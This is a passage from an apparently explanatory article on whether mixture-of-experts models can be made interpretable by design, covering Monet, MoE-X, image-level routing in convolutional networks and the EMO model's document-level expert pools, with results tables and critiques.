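An expert that slightly affects only one class scores almost the same as an expert that two classes completely depend on. The average also leaves out experts whose removal had no effect. Some of the fall follows from arithmetic alone, since 32 experts have to cover about 31 classes each, while 1,024 experts could cover one each.

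The design had little effect on performance. The language model had a validation loss of 2.886 or 2.893, depending on the version, compared with 2.876 for a dense GPT-2 with the same number of parameters. An image model pretrained from scratch gained about one percentage point of accuracy.

The specialisation was also useful in a classifier of face photographs. The researchers adjusted the output of the combination of experts activated by photographs of older women. This raised the accuracy of age predictions for older women from 56% to 87%, but overall accuracy fell from 89% to 85%.

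In *Monet*, Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025) aim to build the equivalent of a sparse autoencoder into a language model's training instead of fitting one to a finished model. Each layer stores 512 first halves and 512 second halves of experts, which can be paired in 512 × 512 ways to give 262,144 experts. The number of parameters therefore grows only with the square root of the number of experts.

As evidence, they report that different experts hold different knowledge, and that they can edit a model's knowledge of a subject, its handling of a language or its toxicity without lowering its general performance. These edits show that knowledge can be separated by groups of experts, but not that each expert holds one concept. A group for biology could work just as well if each of its members held a mixture of biological topics. Individual experts are also less independent than the name suggests,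 because each half of an expert is shared by 512 experts.

*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) introduces MoE-X, which is based on the idea that wide networks with few active neurons are easier to interpret. Such networks take a lot of compute to train directly, but a mixture-of-experts layer is already similar to one, because all its experts' neurons can be treated as a single very wide layer in which every neuron of an unselected expert is zero. MoE-X also keeps activations sparse inside the selected experts and favours sparser experts in its routing. Yang and colleagues report performance comparable to dense models.

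Later work supports part of this reasoning. Herbst and colleagues' single-neuron probes fit it, though only tentatively, because filtering and search favoured the experts. Lasy and colleagues found unrelated features within single experts, which is a reason to want smaller ones. But the rank-one experts are as small as experts can be, and most of them were still mixtures.

Small experts also create the opposite problem, where one concept is split across many experts. In the rank-one model, Ternovtsii and Bilak found a cluster of 36 experts for the numbers 1 to 9, and four more clusters for other kinds of number. A profile of any one of these experts would be accurate but would cover only a small part of how the model handles numbers. In a LessWrong post, *a research bet on sae like expert architectures*, a researcher building on Monet still treats built-in monosemantic experts as a bet that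 could fail.

### Routing whole images

A router that sees one token at a time will almost inevitably sort by word type, because that is what a single token shows most clearly. Routing a larger unit gives the router more information. Pavlitska, Hubschneider and colleagues (2022), in *Sparsely-gated Mixture-of-Expert Layers for CNN Interpretability*, tried this with convolutional networks, which scan images for local patterns. They replaced one block of the network with four smaller experts, and the router chose two of them for each whole image.

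When this layer sat late in the network, each expert gave its largest weights to a recognisable set of classes. One expert's top five were mountain, dolphin, shark, sea and whale. Another's were poppy, orange, rose, tulip and sunflower. A third's were chair, cockroach, telephone, lamp and bottle. Pavlitska and colleagues describe these as natural clusters of concepts, but "mountain" fits poorly in the first group and "cockroach" in the third. The groups may reflect similar-looking pictures, such as blue scenes with a horizon or single objects on a plain background. When the layer sat early in the network, the router sorted images mainly by colour.

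The effect on accuracy depended on how the researchers balanced the load. With a balancing penalty, the late layer's experts specialised and accuracy was 71.95%, against 72.62% for the ordinary network. Switching off overused experts during training raised accuracy to as much as 73.1%, but the experts were less specialised, and in some versions most of them stopped being used. Both results differ from the ordinary network's by more than the standard deviation across repeated runs (0.25 to 0.39 points), but each figure averages only three runs. In a second experiment, on detecting objects in photographs, starting from pretrained weights also improved accuracy but made the division of labour between experts less clear.

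### Making a document's tokens share experts

EMO applies the same idea to text. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, assume that the tokens in one document usually belong to one domain, and make them share a pool of experts during training. If $p_t$ is the router's softmax output for token $t$, the pool for a document of $T$ tokens is

$$\mathcal{D} = \text{the } d \text{ experts with the largest } \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

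Each token then chooses its top $k$ experts from the pool alone. Suppose a layer has four experts, the pool size is two, and one expert runs per token. A short medical document has three tokens:

| Token | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| "patient" | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| "sodium" | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.08 |

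The pool contains experts A and B. An ordinary model would send "the" to expert C, which might come to specialize in grammatical articles. Because C is outside the pool, this model sends "the" to B, which has to learn to handle the word in medical text. The researchers never label any document as medical.

Each document gets a pool of random size, between the number of active experts and the total, so that the model learns to work with subsets of any size. Load balancing covers many documents at once, for the same reason as in the eight-language testbed. Because the average covers the whole document, a later word can change an earlier token's route during training, which can't happen with an ordinary token-choice router.

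EMO has 128 experts per layer, eight active per token, and 14 billion parameters, of which about one billion are active. The researchers trained it and a standard model with the same architecture on the same trillion tokens. They describe the full models as matching, but EMO is slightly behind on four of five measures:

| Benchmark | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Average of nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
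| Average of five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

In the main test, the researchers ranked the experts for each subject in MMLU and MMLU-Pro by average routing probability on a few example questions, then removed all but the highest-ranked. EMO lost about one percentage point with a quarter of its experts and about three with an eighth. The standard model lost more than 10 points with a quarter and about 15 with an eighth. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so a loss of 15 points would remove most of the standard model's margin over guessing. On GSM8K, The Decoder's *Researchers train AI model that hits near-full performance with just 12.5 percent* gives EMO's score as 12.2 with 16 experts, while the standard model fell to 4.9 with half of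 its experts.

Keeping random experts instead soon reduced both models to chance accuracy, so EMO's result depends on which experts remain. A better selection method didn't prevent the standard model's poor performance when few experts were kept, either. But the test doesn't establish how specific each subset is to its subject. The history subset might consist largely of experts for exam questions in general. Testing the mathematics subset on history questions would show how much of the benefit comes from the subject.

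Wang, Bhagia and Min also grouped the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by their routing probabilities. A language model then labelled the clusters. EMO's clusters had labels such as health and wellness, US politics and elections, and film and music reviews, while the standard model's had labels such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

In EMO, tokens from one document mostly fell into the same cluster, which the training nearly requires. Separate documents on the same subject also shared experts, which is more informative because the training doesn't require it. The same pattern appeared in 20 million web documents labeled with 24 domains. The cosine similarity between two domains' expert usage was above 0.6 for most pairs in the standard model, and below 0.4 in EMO, especially in later layers.

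These clusters group tokens, so they don't profile individual experts. An EMO expert could still specialise in verbs within medical and legal text. The average pool during training contains more than half of the experts, so the experts in a pool could easily divide tokens by word type.

### What designed models show about ordinary ones

EMO shows that a router can sort text by subject with little downside. A standard model with the same architecture and data, but without EMO's constraint, sorted mainly by word type, much as Jiang and colleagues found in Mixtral. Readable topic clusters in EMO are therefore no reason to expect them in an ordinary model. In the cosine experiments, by contrast, an ordinary linear router given the same training produced experts as coherent as the cosine router's.

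Wang, Bhagia and Min also tried starting from a standard model and adding the document pool only in a final phase of training. The resulting model was somewhat modular, but less so than EMO. This suggests that developers could make an existing model's routing more readable without retraining it from scratch, although the extra training would change the original routing.

Designed models can also check the profiling methods, as the toy models and the testbed can, but at a more realistic scale. EMO and its standard twin have both been released, and a method for detecting subject specialists should find many more of them in EMO. If it finds about as many in the twin, it is probably picking up word frequency, busy experts or the format of the text.
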